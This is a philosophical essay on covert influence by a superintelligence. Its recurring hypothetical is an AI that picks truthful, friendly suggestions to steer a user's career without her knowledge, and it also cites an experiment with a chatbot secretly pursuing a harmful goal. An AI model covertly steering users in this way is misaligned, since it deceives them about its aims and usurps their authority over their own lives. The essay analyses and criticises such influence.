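# People whose beliefs and lives a superintelligence could shape, and the right to be free from covert influence

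## What does it mean to steer someone's life by talking to them?

Steering a person means choosing what to say or do because of where it will lead their beliefs, values or life. Parents steer their children and teachers steer their pupils, usually with everyone's approval. People call steering "manipulation" when they think it is wrong, or at least suspect, because of how it works on someone's judgement. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), and worries about online technology have driven much of the new interest. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including predicting and persuading people, would make those worries more serious. It might direct someone's life through friendly, truthful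 conversation without anyone noticing.

A hypothetical 24-year-old, Maya, cannot decide between medical training and a friend's theatre company. Most evenings she chats with an AI about weekend trips, films and what to cook, but never about her career. The AI predicts people extremely well, and it is aiming to get her to choose the theatre. When she wants somewhere to go on Saturday, it suggests the one town, out of a dozen that would suit her, where a small troupe is performing. When she wants a film, it picks a good one about people who make things together. It gives her a stew recipe that feeds eight, so she will probably invite the friend. Everything it tells her is true, friendly and useful, but it chose each remark from many equally good ones for its predicted effect on her career. A year later Maya joins the company, and she never learns how the AI chose what to say.

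The case doesn't specify whether the AI is trying to do what is best for Maya or serving someone else's interest, or whether she ends up happier than she would have been as a doctor. Its structure would be the same if the AI had steered her toward medicine instead of the theatre.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) stated a general form of the worry in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argued that an AI built to do what people intend may end up changing what they intend, since people's goals can be influenced, and that truthfulness doesn't prevent this. They also distinguished feeling in control from actually causing one's own actions, so people could lose control while still feeling they had it. They thought AI systems would necessarily converge on this result, but Maya's case needs only the weaker claim that one system could do it.

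### How much of a life can anyone foresee?

No human adviser could do to Maya what the AI does. A career counsellor sees her for an hour, knows only what she chooses to tell, and can't foresee that a recipe for eight will lead to a dinner and the dinner to an offer. An aunt who has known her since birth can guess more, but she isn't there every evening and can't choose between twelve towns by how each would affect a decision months away. People's influence over each other has always been limited, without anyone having to impose the limit, because an adviser can predict and adjust to only a little of another person's life.

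Statistical prediction has not yet moved that limit very far. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used records of 2,121 American families from a study that had followed the children since birth. They tried to predict 484 facts about the families when the child was 15 from survey data collected up to age nine, training up to 15,160 models for each fact. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average every time. The median outcome scored 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen procedure predicted no better than the average. Height, weight and the parents' marital status were among the few fairly predictable outcomes. However, the researchers used conventional methods and left open how newer ones would perform.

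One of the newer models does better. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey and had it predict the next event in a life, such as a degree, a marriage or a change of job. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the best rival method. Most of that lead came from the timing, since on the kind of event alone the score was 61.6% against 58.2%. Every model did worse for people in their twenties, like Maya, and accuracy on event and age together fell towards 25% for that group.

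Mitelut and colleagues suggested that a machine able to predict someone's future choices with more than, say, 30% accuracy could be said to pre-empt that person's agency. LifeSentence has arguably passed that threshold, which seems to be a reason to doubt the threshold, because knowing that a young woman's next recorded event will probably be a certificate at 25 is very different from making her decisions for her.

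Other researchers try to copy individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes AI agents given transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a standard social survey, the agents matched their interviewees' answers 83% as accurately as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached 74%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports more discouraging results. When language models filled in a personality questionnaire on behalf of a particular person, their answers mostly stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

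These studies test predictions of what people will do or say without intervention. To steer Maya, the AI must predict how her year would differ if it made one remark rather than another. Past records are a poor guide to that because they show only what followed the remarks a person actually heard. Experiments on AI persuasion come closer to measuring this ability. The AI's job is easier than the forecasters' in one respect, because it talks to Maya every evening and can adjust to how she responds to each suggestion, without predicting the whole year in advance. Nobody knows how well a system far better than humans at prediction would do this, but in Maya's case we assume it does it very well.

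### Coercion, lying, persuasion and accident

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who compared a manipulative person to the driver of a car, which already moves under its own power while the driver decides where it goes. "Steering" is broader than manipulation, since it also covers a teacher choosing a book for a pupil, but the comparison fits Maya because she was interested in the theatre before the AI did anything.

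Susser and his co-authors also give examples that distinguish her case from more familiar kinds of influence. The manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. She might argue that they will earn more commission because shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings. This is open persuasion, and the staff can weigh the argument and reject it. If the argument fails, she might threaten to sack anyone who goes home. This is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option, though they know what is happening. If she has no authority to sack anybody, the threat is a lie.

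Maya's AI does none of this. It takes away none of her options, including medical school, tells her nothing false, and gives her no argument for the theatre that she could test. It does openly recommend a town and a film. These recommendations are ordinary honest persuasion about how to spend her Saturdays, but not about her career, which neither she nor the AI has mentioned.

Accidents shape lives too. If Maya had stuck a pin in a map and found the barn by chance, the play might have moved her just as much. Susser and colleagues think the difference between accident and deliberate influence matters, because people expect to be unaware of some causes of their choices, but they don't expect somebody to be meddling on purpose.

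Another of their examples comes much closer. A woman who loves martinis and worries about her weight plans an evening of drinking that she herself thinks is unwise. Her friends post articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will probably see them. She reads them and stays sober. The articles are accurate and she approves of the result, but Susser and his co-authors still call this manipulation because the friends influenced her decision without her knowledge. Not every theorist would accept that verdict. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, notes that philosophers describe manipulation by relating it to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and what exactly makes an influence manipulative is itself disputed.

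"Covert influence" is a less loaded term that fits both Maya and the martini drinker. It means influence whose existence, aim or method the person doesn't know and couldn't easily find out. Maya knows that the AI affects her weekends, because she asks it to, but she doesn't know its aim. If she asked whether it was trying to change her career, a truthful AI would have to admit it or decline to answer, but nothing in a chat about stew would prompt her to ask.

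Influence can be open even when people don't understand every cause that acts on them. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. A smoker can tell roughly who put the pictures there and why without knowing any psychology. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to print them, hoping to move smokers on to drink, the same pictures would be covert influence. Calling influence covert doesn't by itself mean it is wrong, since surprise parties depend on covert influence and hardly anyone objects to them.

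### What a right would add to disapproval

Many people will dislike what the AI does to Maya, perhaps with good reason, but that alone doesn't give her a right against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employer owes wages to an employee, who therefore has a claim to them. A rich person may also have a duty to give to charity, but owes it to nobody in particular, so no one charity has a claim to the money.

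Michael Thompson's *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004) distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone. If someone asks an unjustly intrusive question and is told a lie, Thompson thinks the liar may well feel ashamed and may have acted wrongly, but has not wronged the person who pried: "You are the occasion, not the victim, of my fall." But anyone who killed a woman called Sylvia to move up the waiting list for law school would wrong her, and so would anyone who killed her to save five patients with her organs. The duty not to kill Sylvia is owed to her, and a better purpose does not remove it. If the AI owes Maya a duty of this kind, its good intentions, if it has any, may not be enough to excuse it.

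*Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, a philosophical paper on duties that one person owes to another, holds that when such a duty is broken, the person who was owed it should receive the apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If the AI broke a duty to Maya, she is the one with the complaint. A regulator might fine the developer if the AI broke only a general standard of good conduct, but Maya would then have no more say in the matter than any other citizen. She could usually also have waived the AI's duty to her in advance, for instance by telling it that she wanted a push towards the stage. The duty still holds if she doesn't know it was broken, just as an employee whose boss quietly underpays her has a claim to the money before she checks her payslip.

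Maya never made an agreement with the AI about her career, but not all claim-rights need one. A child's right against abuse rests on no contract and binds everybody. A duty needs someone to bear it, so if an AI cannot have duties, this one would have to fall on the people who build or run it. Even if Maya has a claim-right, something else might override it. The link between rights and wronging is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a dissenter, Cornell, who holds that one can wrong people without having owed them such a duty.

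### Three questions about Maya

The "ethical status" of someone in Maya's position involves at least three questions, which people often treat as one. Did the AI wrong her? Are the beliefs and choices she ended up with her own? Has her moral standing changed, so that her consent, opinions and claims on other people now count for less?

Whether Maya's choices are her own is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by beliefs and values that are one's own. It is hard to say which values count as one's own, since nobody builds their values from nothing. Susser and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is *part* author of her life. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, also uses the idea of authorship. It describes a "stealth influence" that works through framing, sequence and warmth, without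 false statements, and it separates whether a person's beliefs are accurate from whether her decision is her own. Maya's beliefs about the town, the film and the stew are all accurate, so the remaining question is whether the decision to join the company is hers.

Whether Maya's choice was her own and whether anyone wronged her are separate questions. Suppose she would have joined anyway, and the AI's months of careful selection made no difference. Her choice then looks as much her own as anybody's, yet the attempt to influence her may still have wronged her. Or suppose there was no AI, and she got caught up in a craze for amateur theatre among her friends. One might doubt that the enthusiasm was really hers without thinking that anyone had wronged her.

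People can easily lose sight of Maya's standing, because doubts about a person's choices readily become doubts about the person. Philosophers of free will discuss what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a victim's mind at once, for example by brain surgery or brainwashing. They commonly conclude that the victim has lost free will. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent. Maya has only had a great many pleasant conversations, and few philosophers have explored how everyday manipulation relates to the global kind. Her new colleagues will want to know whether her signature on the contract binds her. If she later finds out what happened and is glad of it, someone will have to decide how much her approval should count, since the AI helped make her the person who approves. A fraud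 victim keeps her vote and her right to a hearing, and perhaps Maya does too, even if the AI wronged her and the choice was not entirely her own.

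## What makes an influence manipulative?

Many people would say that the AI manipulated Maya, but it is hard to say exactly what they would mean. It told her nothing false, it put no pressure on her, and each of its suggestions was sensible on its own. This rules out the simplest explanations, including some philosophers' view that manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. A doctor applies that kind of pressure when she lets a patient see how upset she will be if he doesn't take his pills. Four other accounts bear more closely on Maya's case, and they disagree about it.

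### Bypassing or perverting reason

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that coercion takes away some of a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them all in place and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one version of the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it. The words "Drink Coke" flash on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys Coke without having thought about it. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much less effective.

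Few familiar kinds of manipulation bypass deliberation entirely. A guilt trip, for example, gives its victim something to think about, usually at length. So if "bypassing reason" means playing no part in someone's deliberation, guilt trips aren't manipulation. But if it means using any influence that isn't strictly rational, the definition includes far too much. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation, even though a suit worn once tells an employer almost nothing about how they work.

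Later philosophers have tried to say more exactly how manipulation damages reasoning. Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason rather than bypassing it, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This seems an improvement, but someone still has to decide which reasons count. What is best for Maya, what she thinks is best and what morality requires might all be different.

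The AI does not bypass Maya's reason in any single conversation. She watches the play, enjoys it and sensibly wonders whether she would like to do that for a living. But Raz's words also apply to how someone forms preferences over a year. Maya takes her growing enthusiasm as evidence of what she wants, which would be reasonable if chance and her own tastes had filled her weekends. Instead, the AI filled them with experiences that all pointed the same way. A jury that hears only true testimony can reason faultlessly and still convict an innocent man if the prosecution picked all of it. *Situating Vulnerability* similarly argues that the harm from AI companions usually builds up over a long series of replies and rarely lies in any one of them.

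However, nobody chooses a career from a fair sample of experiences. If Maya had grown up next door to a theatre and never set foot in a hospital, her evidence would have been just as lopsided, but we wouldn't say that anything had perverted her reasoning. The AI's selection differs because it picked each experience for the conclusion it would lead her to. Raz's account therefore probably covers Maya, if a series of sound steps can add up to a perverted process. We would still need to know what an unperverted process looks like, which his definition alone doesn't settle.

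### Can a nudge give someone a reason?

A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change in how a choice looks to someone, meant to get them to choose better. A surgeon nudges a patient by saying that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die, because patients seem more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Critics complain that many nudges bypass people's reasoning. Defenders often reply that this is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that defence with an example in which Jones and a rival are on a crowded train to the same job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes.

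In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejected both sides' assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. He argued that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. When the surgeon chooses to talk about survival, or a canteen manager puts the salad at eye level, they are in effect recommending an option, and a recommendation from someone well placed to know is a reason to choose it. A person can respond to that reason quickly, without reflecting. Levy concluded that refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

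Levy may be right about how nudges work, but that doesn't show that nudges can't be manipulative. Customers will respond to the salad at eye level in the same way even if the manager put it there because a supplier paid her to. Its position is then poor evidence that they should eat it, but customers who respond automatically won't allow for that. This case fits the definition of another philosopher, Moti Gorin, who thinks that manipulators deliberately use influence that doesn't track reasons, which they can do without bypassing anyone's rationality.

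Maya's AI gives her excellent reasons to visit the town on Saturday. In Levy's terms, it has recommended a day out but not a career, and she can't weigh career advice she doesn't know she is getting.

### Leading someone astray

People often describe manipulators as working their victims like machines. Noggle (1996) used this image in *Manipulative Actions*, describing three "levers" that a manipulator can pull: beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting, and a person acts manipulatively when she tries to move one away from it. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

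Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example of a manipulator. He convinces Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful by dropping hints, drawing attention to a misplaced handkerchief and feeding Othello's baseless jealousy, and he can do most of this without telling an outright lie. Noggle also gives a more ordinary example. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up the layoffs that Jill fears at work because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. Her job may really be in danger, but that has no bearing on which family they should visit.

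People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so we have to choose whose standards to apply. Noggle chose the influencer's. Just as a man who says something false but believes it isn't lying, a man who tries to make you exactly as angry as he thinks you should be isn't manipulating you, even if he has misjudged the situation. On this view, people can know when they are acting manipulatively, so it makes sense to tell them not to.

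The drawback is that nobody who is sincere counts as a manipulator. The philosopher Gillian Brock put to Noggle the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but believes in what he is selling. Noggle accepted that this advertiser manipulates nobody. He said the same of a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, though he added that the racist may be doing something worse. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would make both the advertiser and the racist manipulators, but would also mean that people could manipulate others without knowing it.

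On this account, whether the AI manipulates Maya depends on what the AI thinks. Suppose it believes that the theatre would suit her and that she has been underrating it. The play and the film then bring her feelings closer to what it thinks they should be, and Noggle would call this non-rational counselling. Now suppose that the theatre company is paying for the AI's help, and the AI thinks she would be better off as a doctor. The same play and film become manipulation, because the AI is trying to make the theatre matter more to her than it thinks it should. Even the well-meaning AI might be at fault if it didn't tell her about its plan but thought she ought to take it into account, since Noggle treats deliberately leaving out relevant information as a form of manipulation. His example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries.

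The AI might also have no opinion about which career is better for Maya and only be trying to meet a target. By the 1996 definition, it then doesn't manipulate her, since it isn't trying to lead her astray. That is hard to believe, because an influencer who doesn't care which choice is right for her seems little better than one who knowingly leads her to the wrong one.

Noggle has since broadened his view. He now thinks manipulators get people to make mistakes, including giving in to pressure against their better judgement. This doesn't settle Maya's case either, because nothing in her story shows that joining the company was a mistake.

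### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues don't think manipulation has to make anyone's decision worse. In their view, the martini drinker's friends manipulated her into a better one. A companion paper, *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Strictly speaking, though, they consider only the hiddenness of the influence essential to manipulation.

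Susser and colleagues applied their account to the ride-hailing company Uber, which showed drivers maps that mixed up current and predicted demand, and lined up each driver's next job before the current one had ended. They judged the maps manipulative but not the automatic queue, because drivers could probably see how the queue was influencing them, even if they felt pressured by it.

Open guilt trips are a serious problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing. On Susser and colleagues' general answer to such cases, Mike coerced Janice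 if she couldn't resist. If she could, she gave in to a bad reason, and the decision was still her own. But this seems to define manipulation more narrowly than the ordinary word does. Most people would call Mike manipulative because he did something between forcing his daughter and persuading her, so manipulation probably doesn't have to be hidden.

Klenk also makes a weaker objection. A car salesman invites a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the customer if the customer sees through this. Klenk finds that odd, because whether an action is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, and he worries that victims would be at fault for failing to notice. But Susser and colleagues use "manipulate" as most people use "deceive", to imply success, and they have a separate term,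 "manipulative practices", for methods that a reasonable person would expect to work, so a salesman whose trick fails has still used a manipulative practice. Their view also doesn't imply that victims are at fault, just as a householder doesn't wrong anyone by leaving a door unlocked.

Hiding an influence doesn't seem to be enough to make it manipulative either, at least if the word implies any suspicion of wrongdoing. A man planning a surprise party sends his wife across town for a parcel so that the guests can hide. A teacher reads out a shy pupil's one good paragraph and leaves the bad ones until next week, hoping he will keep writing. Both conceal their aims, but neither seems to do anything wrong. Cohen would count both as manipulation. He thinks people constantly use manipulation to ease awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities, and that it is "not even typically bad".

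Perhaps Maya's AI differs from the husband because it exploits a weakness, while he exploits none unless trusting one's spouse is a weakness. But it isn't obvious what weakness the AI exploits. Good plays move Maya, and no human could spot the pattern in a year of weekend suggestions. The AI relies on those two facts, and not on a phobia, an addiction or a moment of grief. If being unable to spot the pattern counts as a weakness, everybody has it in relation to a superintelligence, and requiring that an influence exploit a weakness adds nothing to requiring that it be hidden. *Situating Vulnerability* treats vulnerability as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure, instead of a trait that only some people have. On that understanding, Maya may be vulnerable to this AI and not at all vulnerable to her aunt.

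The AI influenced Maya's career covertly, so by this account it manipulated her. It also tailored every suggestion to her, which Susser and colleagues think makes hidden influence more worrying.

### Not caring whether someone sees the reasons

Klenk's own account includes open guilt trips because it doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method shows her any reasons she may have to do so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons.

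Klenk illustrates the test with the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. The designers aren't manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders because they help people see a reason to stop and meditate. They are manipulating users if they would have sent whatever kept people opening the app, even though the phone buzzes the same way. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness, but he renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because readers kept picturing lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. He compares such manipulators to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true.

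An obvious objection is that Klenk's definition is too broad. It would count selling ice cream as manipulation, since sellers seldom care whether their customers see good reasons to eat it, and also getting small children into their coats by making it a race. Klenk accepts that much buying and selling is manipulative on his view, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong and that the word shouldn't imply that it is. His position is consistent, but something else must then explain which cases are wrong.

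The definition also seems to miss some cases, because it concerns only the reasons in favour of what the influencer wants. An estate agent might carefully show a couple everything good about a house but hurry them past a damp wall. He cares that they see the reasons for buying it, so he isn't manipulating them by this definition, though they would think he was once they discovered the damp.

Maya's AI meets both conditions. The stew shows her no reason to join a theatre company and only gets her friend to come to dinner. The play does show her a reason, since it teaches her how much she enjoys the theatre, but the AI chose it by the same standard as the stew and would have suggested a card game if it had predicted that one would work better. The AI might no longer count as manipulative if it were redesigned to suggest only things that gave Maya real insight into life in the theatre. It would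 then be like the estate agent, and she would still have learned nothing about medicine.

| Account | What it makes us ask about Maya | Did the AI manipulate her? |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Did the AI pervert the way she formed her preferences? | Not in any one conversation, but arguably over the year |
| Noggle (1996) | Did it try to move her away from what it thought she should believe, want or feel? | Yes, if it thought medicine better for her; probably not otherwise |
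| Susser and colleagues | Did it hide its influence from her? | Yes |
| Klenk | Would it have used these methods even if they had shown her no reasons? | Yes, because it chose them only for their effect |

Perhaps philosophers shouldn't expect a single definition to cover every case. Cohen thinks an influence can be more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has. These include getting into someone's head, exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want and departing from what people expect in the situation. The influence of Maya's AI has at least two of these features, since the AI isn't open with her and people don't expect careers guidance in a chat about stew. It is much less clear whether the effect on her was unwanted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks even a legal right against manipulation could rely on an approximate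 definition.

Barnhill suggests that in practice it often matters more to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. In Maya's case, the features seem to be that the AI hid its aim and that it selected her experiences to favor one conclusion. She could object to either without first defining manipulation.

### Would it survive being revealed?

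A popular test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work, and whether the person would accept it, if the influencer revealed everything. Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour by steps that work "only because the person is unaware" of them, which suggests a version of this test. The test correctly identifies Iago as manipulative, because his plan would probably have failed if he had told Othello that he was mentioning the handkerchief to make him jealous.

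But an influence can pass one half of the test and fail the other. Mike's guilt trip might work just as well after he has explained it to Janice, and she might still resent it. The surprise party fails if anyone reveals it in advance, but the guest of honour usually doesn't mind when she finds out. A teenager may refuse to read a good novel out of stubbornness once he learns that his mother hopes he will. Whether an influence would still work once revealed is therefore a poor guide on its own. Whether the person would accept it seems closer to what matters, although their answer can depend on when they are asked. Maya might have refused at the start of the year and approved at the end, after the AI had helped to change her mind.

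*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure in an experiment with 488 people, who sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some saw notices during the conversation that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no notices.

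This suggests that most of the chatbot's influence depended on people not recognising it, but the experiment tested more than disclosure. The notices also warned people how the tactics might affect them and what harm the hidden incentives could do. Because the notices revealed tactics and incentives together, it's hard to tell which mattered more. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure sometimes backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The notices were also about emotional tactics such as flattery, which Maya's AI doesn't use, so a notice to her could reveal only the hidden aim.

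Much then depends on how the AI reveals it. If the AI says only "I thought you'd like this town," that is true but leaves out what Maya needs to know. It could instead say that it picked the town out of twelve because a troupe is performing there, and that it hopes she will consider the theatre. She might still go, and the influence would then be hard to object to.

However, an AI that predicts people well could predict how Maya would react to each way of telling her, and pick the wording most likely to keep her on course. The disclosure would then be chosen for its effect on her, like the AI's earlier remarks. The test means little unless it is based on how she would respond to a full account from someone with no stake in her response.

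### Does manipulation need an intention?

Noggle thinks that acting manipulatively requires intending to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues think that a manipulator must intend to hide the influence. By stipulation, Maya's AI is aiming at a result, but people dispute whether real AI systems have intentions at all. If manipulation requires intention, a machine might be unable to manipulate anybody, whatever it does to them.

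People seem able to manipulate each other without a definite intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives when she thinks they have neglected her. There is something manipulative about the presents, which make her relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that effect. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone wants to get another person to do something and is reckless about how she does so. Small children can also be manipulative, long before they can devise a plan like Iago's.

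The encyclopedia also describes a program that tries out different notifications and layouts on a website's users and keeps whichever ones get more of them to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It might settle on tricks we would call manipulative if a person had picked them on purpose. Some philosophers would say this is manipulation only in a looser sense, or merely something like it. Others would blame designers who took too little care to prevent it.

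Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, leaves intention out of the definition. She defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness. Her main reason is that data providers, developers and the companies that run the finished system all help to shape what it does, so it can push users in a direction no one involved intended. She therefore looks at outcomes, and lists six marks of AI manipulation: the system changes what someone thinks or does; the change comes mainly from talking to the AI; the person isn't fully aware of it; the means are subtle; the effect may build up over time; and the same system can do this to very many people at once.

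Maya's case fits that description closely, but so do many others that seem innocent. Suppose a language model tends to write in short sentences, and after a year of using it a student does too. The change is gradual and subtle, she hasn't noticed it, and the same thing is happening to millions of other people. It may be worth worrying about, but calling it manipulation obscures an important difference from Maya's case. Maya's AI chose its remarks because they would lead her to the theatre, whereas the student's model had no tendency to choose whatever would change her style.

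That difference doesn't depend on whether an AI has a mind. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* examines manipulation through influence that is not accidental, a category that can include recommender systems and generative AI. One way to tell whether a system's influence is accidental is to ask whether it would have acted differently if it had predicted a different effect. If Maya's AI had predicted that a recipe for eight would make her stay in and study biology, it would have given her another recipe. The website program's influence isn't accidental either, since it would have dropped any notification that didn't increase sales. Both systems select actions for their effects on people, whether or not they have intentions as Iago did.

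Klenk went further and suspected that machines could hardly avoid manipulating people, because most of them could not understand what it means for one thing to be a reason for another. That view is hard to defend now that language models can set out the case for and against medical school in detail. But a system can understand reasons and still choose its remarks only for the outcome they will produce, as Maya's AI does.

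Intention may still matter for blame. A developer who trains an AI to push people towards a particular theatre company intends to steer them. Another developer might reward an AI only for keeping its users cheerful, without knowing that it does so by moving them into livelier careers. Maya could reasonably ask why that developer never checked how the AI was keeping people cheerful.

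## Why would autonomy give people a right against covert influence?

Maya could object that the AI hid its aim, and that it chose her experiences to favour one career. For that objection to amount to a claim-right, someone must have owed her a duty to act differently, and the usual argument for such a duty starts from autonomy:

1. People have a weighty interest in directing their own lives, or an authority to direct them.
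2. Covert steering sets back that interest or usurps that authority.
3. The interest or authority is weighty enough to put others under a duty not to steer people covertly.

If all of this is true, anyone who covertly steers Maya breaks a duty to her and so wrongs her.

If the argument from autonomy rests on an interest, other benefits can make up for a loss of autonomy, which comes in degrees. But an argument from authority is about who gets to decide, so covert influence can usurp people's authority even when it benefits them. For example, a deputy who secretly signs the mayor's letters usurps her authority even if he writes better letters than she does.

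### Why it matters who directs a life

People make many choices that hardly matter, such as which toothpaste to buy, so choosing probably isn't valuable in itself. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, gave a more promising account. It concerns "transformative" choices, such as becoming a parent or, in some cases, starting a career, which lead to experiences that a person can't fully understand beforehand and that change her core values and desires. Akhlaghi argued that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become through such choices, because deciding gives them some authorship of themselves. The right is stronger the more a choice is likely to change someone, so it takes much less to justify interfering with a friend's choice to try her first cheeseburger than with her decision to go to university.

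Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, replied that this right can't hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. Akhlaghi's own example of someone who wants to go on a killing spree suggests the problem. He says that the wrongness of killing outweighs the killer's right, but it is odd to think that the killer had such a right at all. Still, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald agree with him that interfering with other people's transformative choices is justified much less often than people suppose. So Maya's choice of career can matter a great deal even if there is no special right to transformative choices as such.

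A more radical doubt is that people direct their lives much less than they think. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argued that being manipulated is an unavoidable part of being human, and that people are naive about how autonomous their decisions are. This would be a serious objection if autonomy meant deciding without any outside influence. But Raz described an autonomous person as only *part* author of her life, which requires much less. Genes, upbringing and luck have shaped much of Maya's life, but she can still mind very much if somebody else secretly decides a part that she thought was up to her.

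### What covert steering takes from Maya

Maya's loss is harder to identify, because the AI left all her options open and she made the decision herself. She may have lost the chance to respond to reasons. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff, 2024) argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and that influence is fully permissible only if it engages their rational faculties. This rules out mind-altering drugs, subliminal messages and nudges that give no reasons. But the play gave Maya a reason to consider the theatre, so this right would protect her from only part of what the AI did.

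*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), a paper about social media, adds that the reasons people act on should fit their commitments and life plans. It criticises algorithms that get users to act for reasons isolated from everything else they care about. Maya was already drawn to the theatre, so her AI does nearly the opposite. An AI skilled at steering her would pick reasons that fit her existing interests because those are the most likely to work.

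Maya lost the chance to take the AI's plan into account. When her friend urges her to join the company, she can ask whether it is short of actors, argue, allow for the friend's bias or change the subject. She can't respond to the AI's plan in these ways because she doesn't know it exists. This is a loss whether or not her new enthusiasm counts as truly her own, a question on which philosophers disagree.

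However, if Maya had found the barn by chance, she would also have been unaware of something that shaped her choice. If her interest is just in knowing what influences her, luck can damage it as much as the AI can. An account based on authority avoids this problem, because luck can't usurp anybody's authority. Those who prefer to talk about interests can reply that people have a particular interest in not being subject to someone else's plan. Raz held roughly this view. He thought autonomy requires independence from coercion and manipulation by others, as well as suitable mental abilities and an adequate range of options.

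The two versions also differ on attempts at influence that don't change the outcome. If Maya would have joined the company anyway, her interest in directing her life has hardly suffered. On the authority version, she still has a complaint, because the AI tried to make a decision that was hers.

### Is that enough for a duty?

Raz held that someone has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for other people to have a duty. Whether a right exists therefore depends partly on how much the duty would burden those people. He denied a general right to autonomy because an autonomous life depends on a whole society providing worthwhile options, and he doubted that one person's interest could justify burdening so many people. But he thought the value of autonomy could still support narrower rights.

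A duty not to steer people covertly seems easy to fulfil by comparison, since anyone can do so by leaving others alone or being open with them. It would be demanding, though, if it applied to every tactful silence. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) noted that manipulation occurs in friendships, families, markets and every political campaign, and thought it would be "fussy and stern" to try to get rid of it all.

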